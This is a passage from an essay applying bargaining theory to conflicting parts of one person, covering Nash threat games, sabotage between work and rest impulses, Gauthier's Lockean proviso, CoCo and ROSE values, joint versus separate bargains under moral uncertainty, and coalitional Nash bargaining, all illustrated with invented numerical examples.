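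We cannot demand that both parts have room to gain in every case. Jane's choice between deworming pills and soup kitchens leaves none, and splitting the money there seems reasonable. Leaving no room is a more serious fault when the disagreement point is the habit of resting, because the habit prevents the person from ever taking a better compromise that is available.

There are also cases where only one side can gain. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who is saving for a car. He is mostly confident that giving the money to charity is admirable but optional, but he has some confidence in a theory that requires him to give it. By the first theory, it doesn't matter how he uses its share of the money, so its gain is always zero. The Nash product, which multiplies the two gains, is then zero for every option and can't rank them. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that he may give everything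 or only the second theory's share, and they see this latitude as an advantage. But it conflicts with Nash's efficiency axiom, which they also accept, because giving everything is better by one theory and no worse by the other.

The shared body causes the most trouble in the last column. The lottery and the half-shares are the most attractive disagreement points for giving advice, because the person can carry them out and each part gets something. But they fix in advance how much of the person each part controls, which is much of what the bargain was supposed to decide. Of the points in the table that don't do this, stalling is the only one that is possible for the person and that both parts could improve on.

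Even the outcome of stalling may depend on what each part can do to the other while they disagree. The value of (0, 2) was based on the assumption that an undecided person drifts into something restful. If the work part could make them sit at their desk and feel guilty instead, stalling might be worth (0, −2), and the rest part would have much more reason to settle.

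## Threats and sabotage between parts

In 1953 Nash extended his bargaining theory to parties that can threaten each other. His earlier theory took the disagreement point as given, but in the new one the parties' choice of threats determines it.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe Nash's game in two stages. Each party first independently chooses what it would do if there were no agreement. Together these choices set a disagreement point, and the Nash rule then picks the outcome relative to it. Each party therefore chooses its threat for the effect on the agreement, even if carrying it out would be unpleasant. The disagreement point is called the *threat point* when neither party can improve its agreed outcome by changing its threat.

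Suppose that when the work and rest parts fail to agree, a coin toss decides which of them directs the day. Without sabotage, this gives the random-dictator point, (5, 3). But the part that loses the toss can still sabotage the day. If the work part wins, the rest part can procrastinate, which turns a full work day from (10, 0) into (2, −1). If the rest part wins, the work part can spoil the day with guilt, which turns a full rest day from (0, 6) into (−1, 2). These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and each kind of sabotage leaves the part that uses it one unit worse off.

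| Who threatens | Disagreement point | Agreed outcome | Full rest days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | (5, 3) | (6.5, 3.56) | 19% |
| Rest part only | (1, 2.5) | (5.17, 4.06) | 35% |
| Work part only | (4.5, 1) | (8, 3) | 0% |
| Both parts | (0.5, 0.5) | (7.58, 3.16) | 5% |

Each part does best by threatening, whatever the other does. Threatening guilt raises the work part's agreed utility from 6.5 to 8 if the rest part makes no threat, and from 5.17 to 7.58 if it does. Threatening procrastination raises the rest part's agreed utility from 3.56 to 4.06 if the work part makes no threat, and from 3 to 3.16 if it does. So both threaten, then agree that the person will take breaks on 95% of days and rest completely on the others, and neither carries out its threat.

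The work part does better out of this because its threat is more efficient. On the stretch of the frontier between full rest and breaks, the Nash rule gives the work part

8 + *d*₁/2 − 4*d*₂/3,

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the disagreement utilities of the work part and the rest part. Taking one unit from the rest part's disagreement utility therefore helps the work part as much as adding 8/3 of a unit to its own. Guilt costs the rest part two units on average, since the rest part wins only half the tosses, and costs the work part half a unit. Procrastination costs the work part four units and the rest part half a unit, but a unit of the work part's utility counts for less here.

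A threat can help the part that makes it, even if carrying it out would leave that part much worse off. If the work part makes no threat, the rest part gets better terms by threatening to procrastinate, as long as procrastination would make a work day less than 3 units worse for the rest part.

The rest part would prefer a ban on threats, which would give it 3.56 instead of 3.16. The work part would refuse, because it would lose more than one unit. Abreu and Pearce point out that the Nash rule always selects an efficient outcome, so one party can gain from a change of threats only if the other loses. Two parties can therefore never both gain from a treaty against threats, although both would gain from a treaty against actual sabotage.

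The bargaining rule also affects which part gains from mutual threats. The work part gains under Nash's rule, but the rest part gains under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules. If the parts use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in the second stage, each still does best to threaten, and when both do, full rest rises from 19% of days to 24%. Under the egalitarian rule, it rises from 27% to 45%.

Nash also gave axioms for this solution. Some resemble those of his earlier theory, and two others concern threats. The first says that a party never gains by losing some of its threats. The second says that, for either party, there is a way to limit both parties to one threat each without making that party better off. The example is consistent with the first, since the rest part would get 3 instead of 3.16 if it could not procrastinate.

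Threats become more complicated when there are more parts. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) applies bargaining theory to agents who cannot communicate and notes that the threat point might no longer be unique with more than two parties. Parts could also make threats together. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* analyses a game in which every set of players chooses a joint threat. In a person who also wants company, the parts that want company and rest could both punish a day spent working alone.

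### Worse than not bargaining at all

In the worked case, both parts end up with more than the coin toss would have given them, but this isn't guaranteed. Treutlein gives an example in which two players would get (3, 3) if each did what was best for itself given what the other was doing. The second player has another action, which would lower its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. With (−3, 2) as the threat point, the Nash rule gives them (2.5, 4.75). (Treutlein reports this as (5.5, 2.75), measured from the threat point.) The first player gets less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining. If they had bargained from (3, 3), the Nash rule would have given them 4 each.

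The same thing can happen to the rest part if guilt is severe enough. Suppose a guilty day of rest is worth −20 to it instead of 2. The threat point is then (0.5, −10.5) and the agreed outcome is (8.75, 1.88), so the person works straight through on three days in eight and never takes a full day off. The rest part's 1.88 is less than the 3 it would have got from a coin toss without bargaining or sabotage. It can't return to the coin toss by refusing to bargain, because the work part has committed to causing guilt if it refuses.

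This makes the threat point a poor baseline for advice. Few people would accept that they should rest less because they are capable of feeling terrible about resting. It is more plausible as a description, since some people seem to work to keep guilt away. On this theory, they rarely feel guilty because they hardly ever rest enough to trigger it.

### Whether a part could carry out a threat

The random-dictator point assumes that the winning part has full control for the day. If it did, the losing part could neither procrastinate nor cause guilt, and (5, 3) would remain the disagreement point. Sabotage is possible only if control is divided even when one part is nominally in charge. For example, the work part might make the person sit at the desk while the rest part controls their attention. Two people have separate control automatically because each has a body, but for parts of one agent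 it is an extra assumption about how the agent works.

Even a part with enough control to carry out a threat might not do so. Once the work part has won the toss, procrastinating gives the rest part −1 and cooperating gives it 0, so if it decides again then, it cooperates. The same reasoning applies to guilt, and if both parts can foresee that neither threat would be carried out, neither has any effect. Treutlein objects to the threat point because it assumes that a party can commit to an action it would not otherwise want to take.

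Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, discusses the same problem of credibility between states. Saying that you would fight doesn't make it true, and even if it is true, others may not believe you. Nations have bluffed, and they have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds. Bluffing may be harder inside one person, since both parts can draw on the same memories. If a person remembers many mornings when the urge to procrastinate faded by ten o'clock, the part that wants to work has little reason to concede anything to that urge.

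A part can make a threat credible by arranging in advance for it to be carried out automatically. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026), an essay on conflict between an agent's successive moments, gives the example of someone who wants to get up at six but expects to ignore the alarm. They can set alarms on several devices or make them hard to turn off. The part that controls the evening can then make staying in bed unpleasant for the part that controls the morning, without relying on its own resolve at that point.

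A part might also be too simple to reconsider. An urge to put off work doesn't consider whether procrastinating is worth it today. But if the rest part procrastinates automatically whenever the person works without its agreement, it hasn't chosen to do so, and (2, −1) is just the result of a forced day of work. The facts then fix the disagreement point at (1, 2.5) or (0.5, 0.5), and we can apply the ordinary Nash rule. We need Nash's game of threats only for parts that are sophisticated enough to choose a threat but still able to bind themselves to carry it out.

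#### A reputation for stubbornness

Repetition can also make threats credible. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two parties collect payoffs every period while they bargain, so they actually carry out their threats until one gives in. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which makes a fixed demand and never accepts less. A rational party can imitate such a type and hope that the other side concedes.

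Suppose the work part demands 7.58 and causes guilt while it waits, and the rest part demands 4.06 and procrastinates. Both get 0.5 a day until one gives in. The rest part would get 3.16 a day by giving in, so it loses 2.66 each day it waits. If the work part gives in first, the rest part gets 0.91 more on every later day than if it had given in itself. The work part loses 4.67 each day it waits, and would gain 2.42 a day if the rest part gave in first.

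The rest part's prize is small compared with the cost, so it will hold out only if it expects the work part to give in soon. In the model, the work part must give in at a rate of about 2.9 times the interest rate (which measures impatience) to keep the rest part willing to wait. The rest part has to give in at only about 1.9 times the interest rate to keep the work part waiting.

This gives the work part an advantage. A rational work part would probably have given in early, so each day it holds out is strong evidence that it is stubborn, and its reputation for stubbornness grows faster than the rest part's. When stubborn types are very rare, the rest part almost certainly gives in at the start. A greedier demand would not have helped it, because asking for more makes the other side less willing to concede.

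Abreu and Pearce prove that, as the chance of stubbornness shrinks to zero, the payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game. The result requires one of the possible stubborn types on each side to make exactly Nash's demand and carry out Nash's threat. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), they say that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated play than in Nash's one-off game.

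The model describes fairly well a person who goes through the same conflict every free day and has learned which of their moods will pass. But it solves the problem of enforcing threats by assuming that the parties can enforce agreements. As soon as one side gives in, they sign a contract that governs the rest of the game. Without contracts, many divisions remain possible, even with stubborn types. The parts of a person can't sign such a contract, so the part that wants rest may give in on Monday and make the same demand on Tuesday.

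### Moments that distrust each other

In Nash's game, the parts threaten each other and then reach an efficient agreement. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes how an agent can fail to reach one. The paper treats each moment of the agent as a separate player who chooses one action. All the players want the largest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each has beliefs about how its successors will react to its action. The agent is *locally rational* if every player chooses the best action given its beliefs.

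An invented example shows how such an agent can get stuck. Every day the person can take breaks (worth 3), grind through without any (worth 1), or waste the day (worth 0). Each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. Suppose every day's self believes that if it takes breaks, discipline will collapse and all later days will be wasted, but that if it grinds, later selves will grind too. Grinding is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while taking breaks is worth 3 today and nothing afterwards, so every day's self grinds.

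Every self is correct about what will happen, because none of them ever tests the belief about breaks. The person keeps up a regime worth 10 when daily breaks would be worth 30. A bargaining rule can't help, because all the selves already rank daily breaks first, and any efficient rule would select that option from any disagreement point. The selves don't trust each other to stick to it.

The essay illustrates this with Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He works late because he doesn't believe his future selves would use an early night to get more done. The essay contrasts him with Charlie, who also works late, but because she would feel guilty about going to bed after a slack day. The next day is then slack as well. Her guilt is closer to the work part's threat in the earlier example, except that it keeps producing days that are bad for work.

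If one of the selves did take breaks, its successors would have little reason to carry out the punishment. The next day's self would expect the following days to be wasted whatever it did, so it would do better to take breaks and get 3 than to waste the day and get 0. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that each player's plan must be a best response from every point in the game, including points the players would never reach if they all followed their plans.

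The essay argues that this test is too strict, because people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer serve a purpose, for instance out of vengefulness. It suggests that an agent's threats against itself are credible if they fit its identity, meaning its model of what sort of agent it is. For example, someone who sees themselves as hopeless without strict discipline might well give up after a day with breaks. *Tenable threats when Nash equilibrium is the norm*, by Forges and Sákovics, offers another test for finite games in which players treat equilibrium play as the norm. This test can also conflict with reasoning backwards from the end of the game.

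Identity can also help the parts cooperate. In the essay's example, sobriety has become part of who a recovering alcoholic is, so she doesn't calculate how a drink would affect her predictions about herself. Her self at each moment can rely on her selves at other moments to stay sober. The essay conjectures that some class of locally rational agents can be understood as following a shared identity in this way, but it doesn't yet state or prove a theorem.

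### A baseline without harm

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a way to keep threats out of a bargain. In his theory of morality as a rational agreement, the disagreement point must satisfy what he called the Lockean proviso. Roughly, nobody may make another person worse off, except where this is necessary to avoid making themselves worse off. Both are judged against how they would have fared if they had never interacted, so what someone could extract by threatening harm doesn't count toward the disagreement point.

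The proviso clearly rules out sabotage. Procrastinating leaves both parts worse off than an ordinary day of work, so the rest part can't justify it as self-protection. The proviso rules out guilt for the same reason.

The proviso is much harder to apply to everything else. Two people can usually imagine how they would have fared without each other. Alone in the body, the work part would get 10 every day, and the rest part would get 6. No day is worth (10, 6), so no agreement could give both parts what they would have had alone. By this standard, every hour that one part uses makes the other worse off, so nearly every use of the body would need the exception for protecting oneself.

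So the proviso, like the resource shares, works only after someone has divided the body's time. If each part gets half the days, the baseline is (5, 3) and the outcome is (6.5, 3.56). Treutlein similarly writes that rational agents should arguably refuse to treat a threat as the baseline, but that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on some default outcome.

The work part might also ask why it should accept the baseline when threats would get it 7.58. Gauthier answers that anyone who wants to cooperate must approach others on these terms from the start. The obvious way for people to enforce such a norm is to refuse to deal with those who break it. But a rest part can refuse to cooperate only by procrastinating, which the proviso was supposed to prevent.

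### CoCo and ROSE values

The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", builds threats into the solution. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed it for parties who can pay each other in a common currency. It divides a game into a cooperative problem, in which the parties seek the largest total and share it equally, and a contest over the difference between their payoffs. The loser of the contest pays the winner.

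At the earlier prices, a unit of utility is worth £10 to the work part and £20 to the rest part. The best total is £140, from a day with breaks, so each part starts with £70. In the contest, the work part tries to raise the difference between its disagreement payoff and the rest part's, and the rest part tries to lower it. Both use sabotage, and the threat point, (0.5, 0.5), is worth £5 to the work part and £10 to the rest part. Half of that £5 difference moves from the work part to the rest part, so the work part ends up with £67.50 and the rest part with £72.50. Without sabotage, the work part would have received £65 and the rest part £75.

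The CoCo value is also the result of Nash's threat game when payments are possible. It therefore favors a party that can harm the other while losing little itself. It also requires a currency, which the parts of one person don't have.

Treutlein suggests that 2022 work on threat-resistant bargaining by a writer known as Diffractor may help with the problem of disagreement points. That work introduced the ROSE value, which is meant to remove the reward for threats. The ROSE value can't satisfy all of CoCo's axioms, since only CoCo does. The axiom hardest to reconcile with that aim is that having more options never hurts a party, which Nash's theory of threats also assumes in substance.

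Suppose that, in the work-and-rest case, the rule ignores sabotage that a part could have avoided but accepts behaviour the part can't help. If the work part can choose whether to cause guilt, the rule ignores the threat and gives the work part 6.5. If it can't help causing guilt, the rest part's outcome from winning the toss is a guilty rest day, and the work part gets 8. So the work part does better if it can't control itself. A rule that ignores threats gives the parts a reason to turn them into compulsions, whereas Nash's rule gives them a reason to make threats openly. If the parts can shape the person's habits, the compulsions might be worse.

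### Settling a little at a time

Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, accept that power affects the outcome but model its effect differently. They imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of €10. If they fight over it in court, costs take up €7, and the stronger sibling gets €2 and the weaker one €1. Each will insist on at least that much, so they may as well agree to it now and argue only about the remaining €7. A fight over the €7 would again waste some of it and give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker one. They therefore settle another portion in the same ratio, and so on until nothing is left to dispute.

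The stronger sibling ends up with €6.67 and the weaker with €3.33. Under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, they would share the €7 equally and get €5.50 and €4.50. In this example, the weighted Nash rule also gives €6.67 and €3.33 if it divides the whole €10 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a disagreement point of zero. The weights come from how the siblings would fare in a fight, so nobody has to choose them separately.

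The method rests on one axiom, that the agreement should not depend on options that some party finds worse than disagreement. Applying it repeatedly requires a *disagreement function*, which specifies what would happen if the parties fought over any smaller set of options. Esteban and Sákovics prove in an earlier draft, *Endogenous bargaining power*, that the process leads to a single efficient agreement under two conditions. At least one party must always get more from a fight than from its worst possible agreement, and small changes in what is at stake must not cause jumps in the outcome of a fight.

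For the work and rest parts, a first fight with sabotage on both sides gives (0.5, 0.5), which is 5% of the most the work part could get and about 8.3% of the most the rest part could get. If each part keeps the same percentage of its largest possible further gain in every later fight, their successive agreements lead to about (5.17, 4.06), with full rest on 35% of days. The Nash rule, applied once from the same threat point, prescribes full rest on 5% of days. The rest part does much better when the two bargain in small steps because it loses a smaller share of what it wants in each fight.

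People sometimes settle part of an inner conflict and leave the rest open, for instance by deciding that they will stop by ten at night whatever happens and arguing with themselves only about the evening. This works only if the partial agreement holds while the rest of the dispute continues. Esteban and Sákovics compare it to countries at war that still refrain from bombing civilian targets. They argue that breaking such an agreement differs from an ordinary move in the conflict, because the other side can see it and respond.

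The method doesn't remove threats, since a part that can do more damage may still get more. It also requires much more information than the other rules, because we have to know how the parts would fare in every smaller dispute as well as in a complete breakdown. And it works only if a fight leaves at least one part with something. If the person dithers and both parts get nothing, (0, 0), however little is in dispute, the parts never secure a first portion to build on, and the method doesn't rule out any outcome.

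## Which parts bargain, and over how many decisions at once

In the examples so far, the person has had one work part and one rest part, and sometimes a part that wants company. These parts have bargained over one repeated choice, how to spend a free day. Neither the bargaining rule nor the disagreement point determines whether this setup is right. The same person might have several rest parts, and the parts might strike one bargain over many different decisions or bargain over each one as it comes up. How the person is divided into parts and how many decisions each bargain covers can both change what the person does.

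### One video-game part or five

Garrabrant imagines someone who is two-thirds in favour of saving the world and one-third in favour of playing video games. This person could be in any of five kinds of world, which count equally. An hour spent saving the world does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on up to world 5. An hour of games is equally enjoyable in all of them.

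If the person had to divide their time in the same way in every world, the weighted Nash rule would give two-thirds of it to saving the world. But both parts can do better if the person works more where work achieves more. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of time that goes to saving the world in world *i*. The world-saving part's utility is

*S* = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅,

and the video-game part's utility is the total time left for games, *G* = 5 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅). The disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, which is zero for both.

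In world *i*, a little more work adds *i* units to *S* for every unit it takes from *G*. Under the weighted Nash rule, this is an improvement if (2/3)*i*/*S* is greater than (1/3)/*G*. If the person plays games all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and works all the time in the others, *S* is 12 and *G* is 2. More work is then an improvement only where *i* is greater than 3, and less work only where *i* is less than 3. Neither change is possible, because the person already works all the time in the worlds above 3 and not at all in those below. World 3 is exactly on the borderline, and any change there lowers the product slightly. So this is the Nash outcome.

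Garrabrant thinks this model misdescribes the wish to play games. The world-saving part may care equally about every world, but his own video-game part wants to play in *this* world and mostly doesn't care what happens in others. He calls this a local preference. On this view, a person who doesn't yet know which world they are in has five video-game parts, one for each world, and none of them will give up its own games so that another can play more.

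He therefore divides the video-game part's weight of 1/3 into five weights of 1/15. The part in world *i* has utility 1 − *p*ᵢ. At the new optimum, (2/3)*i*/*S* equals (1/15)/(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the time for games in world *i* is *S*/(10*i*). Games in each world lower *S* by *S*/10, or by *S*/2 in total. Without games *S* would be 15, so *S* = 15 − *S*/2, which gives *S* = 10. The person therefore plays games for 1/*i* of their time in world *i*.

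| Time spent on saving the world | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | *S* | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share in every world | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One video-game part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Five local parts | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

A single video-game part cares only about total time, so all the games go to the worlds where they take the least away from saving the world. With five local parts, each contributes a factor to the product, which would be zero if any of them got nothing, so the person never works all the time, even in world 5. In world 1 they don't try to save the world at all, but Garrabrant doesn't think this exploits the world-saving part, because that part prefers the effort to go where it achieves more.

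Garrabrant's evidence for local preferences is introspective. He reports that if he asked his video-game part before he knew which world he was in, it would prefer an equal amount of games in every world to a larger total concentrated in a few. But a single part could have the same preference if extra games became less and less enjoyable. Suppose its utility in each world is the square root of the time it gets there. With a weight of 1/3, the Nash outcome then has the person spend about 0%, 64%, 84%, 91% and 94% of their time on saving the world, so they play in every world even though there is only one video-game part. Garrabrant's other observation, that the part doesn't care much about other worlds at all, does support his division.

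The same issue arises within an ordinary day. Suppose a person gets twice as much done per hour in the morning as in the afternoon, and that work and rest have equal weights. If a single rest part cares only about total rest, then under the Nash rule the person works all morning and rests all afternoon. If morning rest and afternoon rest are instead separate parts, each with half the single rest part's weight, the person works for 62.5% of the morning and 25% of the afternoon. Dividing the rest parts further, into one for each hour, changes nothing if the hours within each half of the day are equally productive.

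### Copies of the same part

Garrabrant's five parts change the outcome because they want different things. If all five had been identical, each caring about the total time for games, the person would have done the same as with one video-game part, since five factors of *G*^(1/15) multiply to *G*^(1/3).

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this *clone independence* as an advantage over "my favourite theory", an approach to moral uncertainty under which people act on the moral theory they find most likely. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in one theory and 40% in another. If we split the first theory into two versions with 30% each, the second becomes the favourite, even though the person's moral views haven't changed.

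As the earlier example with two rest parts showed, the unweighted Nash rule also lacks clone independence. Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that the rules satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly those we get by applying the ordinary Nash rule to replicated players. For example, giving a part a weight of 2/3 has the same effect as counting it twice and its opponent once. So someone who uses the unweighted rule to avoid choosing weights still chooses them when deciding how many parts there are.

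In the work-and-rest example, counting a part more than once has very uneven effects. Increasing the number of rest parts from two to three raises the share of days spent fully resting from a third to half. But with one rest part, the person takes breaks every day with up to four work parts, and works straight through on 17% of days with five.

The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules ignore copies that always receive the same utility. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) considers another kind of division, in which a player's payoff can be split in any way between two agents who formally count as independent, and shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not immune to it. Suppose the rest part consists of a part that wants naps and a part that wants novels, and that they can divide the rest part's utility between them however they like. Each could then get up to 6 if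 it took everything. The rules have the person rest completely on the following shares of days:

| Rule | One rest part | Two identical copies | Two parts that divide the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, unweighted | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 23% | 23% | 52% |
| Egalitarian | 45% | 45% | 68% |

With this kind of division, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of the new parts the same fraction of 6 as the work part gets of 10, so together they get twice that fraction of 6. The egalitarian rule gives each new part as much as the work part gets. Under the weighted Nash rule, the person still takes breaks every day if the nap and novel parts share the original weight of 0.5 equally.

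This is a strong reason to prefer the weighted Nash rule for parts of one agent. People are easy to count, but it is unclear whether wanting a nap and wanting to read a novel are two desires or one. Under this rule, the outcome doesn't depend on how the parts are counted if they are identical or can share a total freely. In Garrabrant's example, though, it depends on what each part cares about, so someone still has to find that out.

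### Separate bargains and joint bargains

Garrabrant's person makes one bargain that covers all five worlds. If they instead waited to find out which world they were in and bargained only about that one, they would spend two-thirds of their time on saving the world, whichever of the five it was. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar comparison between bargaining over two unrelated moral decisions together and bargaining over each separately.

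Their character Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She also has $1 million to give either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense moral theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one person over letting two die, and strongly favours spending the money on extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless, and strongly opposes killing. In the following table, the utilitarian value comes first:

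| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, with the worst available result for each theory as the disagreement point, then under the Nash rule Jenny should toss a fair coin for each decision. The stakes for each theory are much higher in one decision than in the other, but this doesn't affect the Nash outcome, because rescaling a theory's values within a single decision leaves that outcome unchanged. The two tosses are worth 0 on average under both theories, and a quarter of the time Jenny both kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which is terrible according to both theories.

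If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each can concede the decision that matters less to it. Jenny then lets two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, and the two choices together are worth 9 to each theory. The disagreement point is now (−10, −10), which combines each theory's worst payoff on the Pareto frontier, so each theory gains 19.

The joint bargain is also much less sensitive to Jenny's confidence in each theory, giving the same answer for any confidence in the utilitarian theory between 5% and 95%. At 90%, separate bargains would give her a 90% chance of killing the one person and a 90% chance of funding work on extinction risk, which is worth 8 to the utilitarian theory and −8 to its rival. So the joint bargain is better even for the utilitarian theory, which would win most of the lotteries.

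Changing the rule doesn't solve the problem with separate bargains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also prescribes two fair coin tosses. The egalitarian rule does far worse, if we treat the numbers as being on a common scale. In each decision, the theory with less at stake can gain at most 1, so equal gains require choosing its preferred option 95% of the time. Jenny therefore kills the one person with 95% probability and helps the homeless with 95% probability, which gives an average of −8.1 on each theory.

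Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem that the Nash approach's recommendations depend on how we group decisions. In principle, the correct model would be a single bargain over everything the agent will ever decide, but nobody can work that out. A usable theory must therefore work on smaller decisions, and since there is no single correct way to divide a life into decisions, it should give consistent answers for a wide range of divisions. The Nash rule doesn't do this, but maximising expected moral value does, as long as the theories agree that the decisions are separable. If the numbers in Jenny's table are on a common scale, funding extinction risk gains 19 for one theory and loses 1 for the other, and letting two people die does the reverse. Adding up the values gives the same recommendation whether she considers the decisions together or separately.

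This difficulty didn't arise in the free-day examples because every day offered the same options with the same values. If a week contains a deadline on Tuesday and a friend's wedding on Saturday, the parts can trade one day for the other, which they couldn't do if they bargained over each day separately.

We can partly answer the practical objection, because once we know the outcome of the joint bargain, we can use its local weights to decide each matter separately. Both theories gain 19 in Jenny's joint bargain and she is equally confident in them, so the local weights are equal, and adding up the values on the table's scale recovers the joint agreement. A person could therefore estimate the exchange rate from a rough view of the decisions they expect to face, and then apply it day by day. But the rate depends on which decisions they expect and how likely they think each one is. Someone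 who wrongly expects many important work decisions next year may let the part that wants rest win too often now.

#### Who gains from a joint bargain

Jenny argues for joint bargaining on the grounds that both theories benefit. In Garrabrant's example, both parts also benefit if there is a single video-game part, and each gets 20% more than it would from separate bargains in each world. With five local video-game parts, one per world, not every part benefits. The world-saving part gets 10 either way. The video-game parts in worlds 1 and 2 get more time than they would from separate bargains, the part in world 3 gets the same, and those in worlds 4 and 5 get less. In world 5, time for games falls from a third to a fifth.

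No other joint agreement would make every part better off than under separate bargains either, because more games in any world reduce what the world-saving part achieves. If the disagreement point were the result of separate bargains, the local parts would have nothing to negotiate about. The joint bargain takes time from the part in world 5 only because the disagreement point used in that bargain gives that part no games.

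Garrabrant describes his calculation as close to the most *updateless* version, meaning that the person follows the plan they would have chosen before learning which world they are in. He allows that there could be an argument for playing more games than this, since the parts that care from other worlds aren't present to enforce what they want. That argument is strongest in world 5, where the local part is asked to honour a bargain that never offered it anything better than separate bargaining would have. Jenny's theories, by contrast, both care about both decisions, although the one that benefits first still has to keep its side of the agreement later.

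### Two parts against a third

If two parts fail to agree, each is left on its own, but with three parts, two might still reach an agreement that excludes the third. The Nash rule as described so far ignores this possibility, because it represents disagreement only by what each part gets if nobody agrees.

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend the rule to parties who can form smaller groups. A group *blocks* a proposed outcome if it has an alternative that would make every member better off. The extended rule discards blocked outcomes, then picks the remaining one with the largest product of gains. It still measures each party's gain from its own disagreement utility, not from what the party could get in a smaller group.

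In the paper's simplest example, three players divide 1 unit of a transferable payoff. Players 1 and 2 could produce 0.8 without player 3, and no other pair or individual could produce anything. The ordinary Nash rule gives everyone 1/3, but the first two players would block this division because they could leave and take 0.4 each. Giving one of them 0.4 is enough to keep them from leaving, because that player then has no reason to go. The paper's rule therefore selects (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3).

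If the pair's alternative worked like a disagreement point, each member of the pair would start with 0.4 and all three players would divide the remaining 0.2 equally, which gives about (0.47, 0.47, 0.07). Under Vohra and Ray's rule, the alternative works like the second buyer's offer in the house sale, which mattered only if it was better than the agreement the parties would have reached anyway.

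This result depends heavily on a new axiom, the *expansion axiom*. Suppose the rule selects one of two outcomes that no group blocks. The axiom requires that we can multiply each player's payoffs in both outcomes by some factor greater than 1, without changing the groups' alternatives, and the rule will still select the same outcome. Where groups have no useful alternatives, this follows from scale invariance. Vohra and Ray consider the axiom natural and weak, but they also describe a rule that satisfies every other axiom in their proof and subtracts an average of what players could get in smaller groups. Someone who thinks that powerful allies should strengthen a part's bargaining position in general could reject the expansion axiom.

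#### Which alliances are credible

Vohra and Ray assume that a group that leaves will bargain by the same rule, and that even smaller groups might then leave it, so the pair in the example can't threaten to leave with just any division of its 0.8. In principle, we have to work out every smaller group's agreement first. But Vohra and Ray prove that if each group's feasible set is convex, we can calculate the ordinary Nash outcome for each smaller group, ignoring further departures, and treat that as its only threat. The feasible set is convex when the group can use random mixtures.

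Limiting threats in this way can make agreement possible where it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose that *any* two of the three players could produce 0.8. If a pair could divide its 0.8 however it liked, then for any division of the 1 unit among all three, some pair could do better on its own. But if every pair would split its 0.8 equally, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is stable, even though it gives identical players different amounts. The third player would gain by joining either of the others, but neither would get more than the 0.4 they already have.

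In the earlier example of a person with work, rest and company parts, those parts get (10, 0, 5) from a day in the office, (0, 6, 5) from a day with friends, (10, 6, 0) from a day on the hobby, and nothing from dithering. With equal weights, the ordinary Nash rule divides the time equally among office, friends and hobby days, which gives the parts (6.67, 4, 3.33) per day on average.

Now suppose that the work and rest parts can together keep the person at home, but no single part or other pair can control the day. They could have the hobby every day, which is worth (10, 6) to them, so they block the equal mixture. To prevent this, the agreement must give the work part its full 10 or the rest part its full 6. The outcome is either half office and half hobby, worth (10, 3, 2.5), or half friends and half hobby, worth (5, 6, 2.5). Compared with the equal mixture, the company part loses in both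 cases, and so does one of the allies. The rest part gets 3 instead of 4 in the first outcome, and the work part gets 5 instead of 6.67 in the second. Alternating between the two outcomes wouldn't be stable, because both allies would get less than they could from the hobby.

If any two of the three parts could take control of the day, the only outcomes that no pair would block are the three in which every day is the same kind of day. Each gives two parts everything they want and the third nothing, so the Nash product is zero in all three and the Nash rule can't choose between them. A mind that worked by majority vote would have this problem, and the Nash rule, which usually prevents a part from being left with nothing, would fail to do so.

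#### When the excluded part shares the body

In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, an earlier version of their paper, Ray and Vohra (2024) define a group's threat only by what its own members would get. Leaving out the effect on non-members is a serious limitation for parts of one agent, because whatever two parts make the body do also happens to the third.

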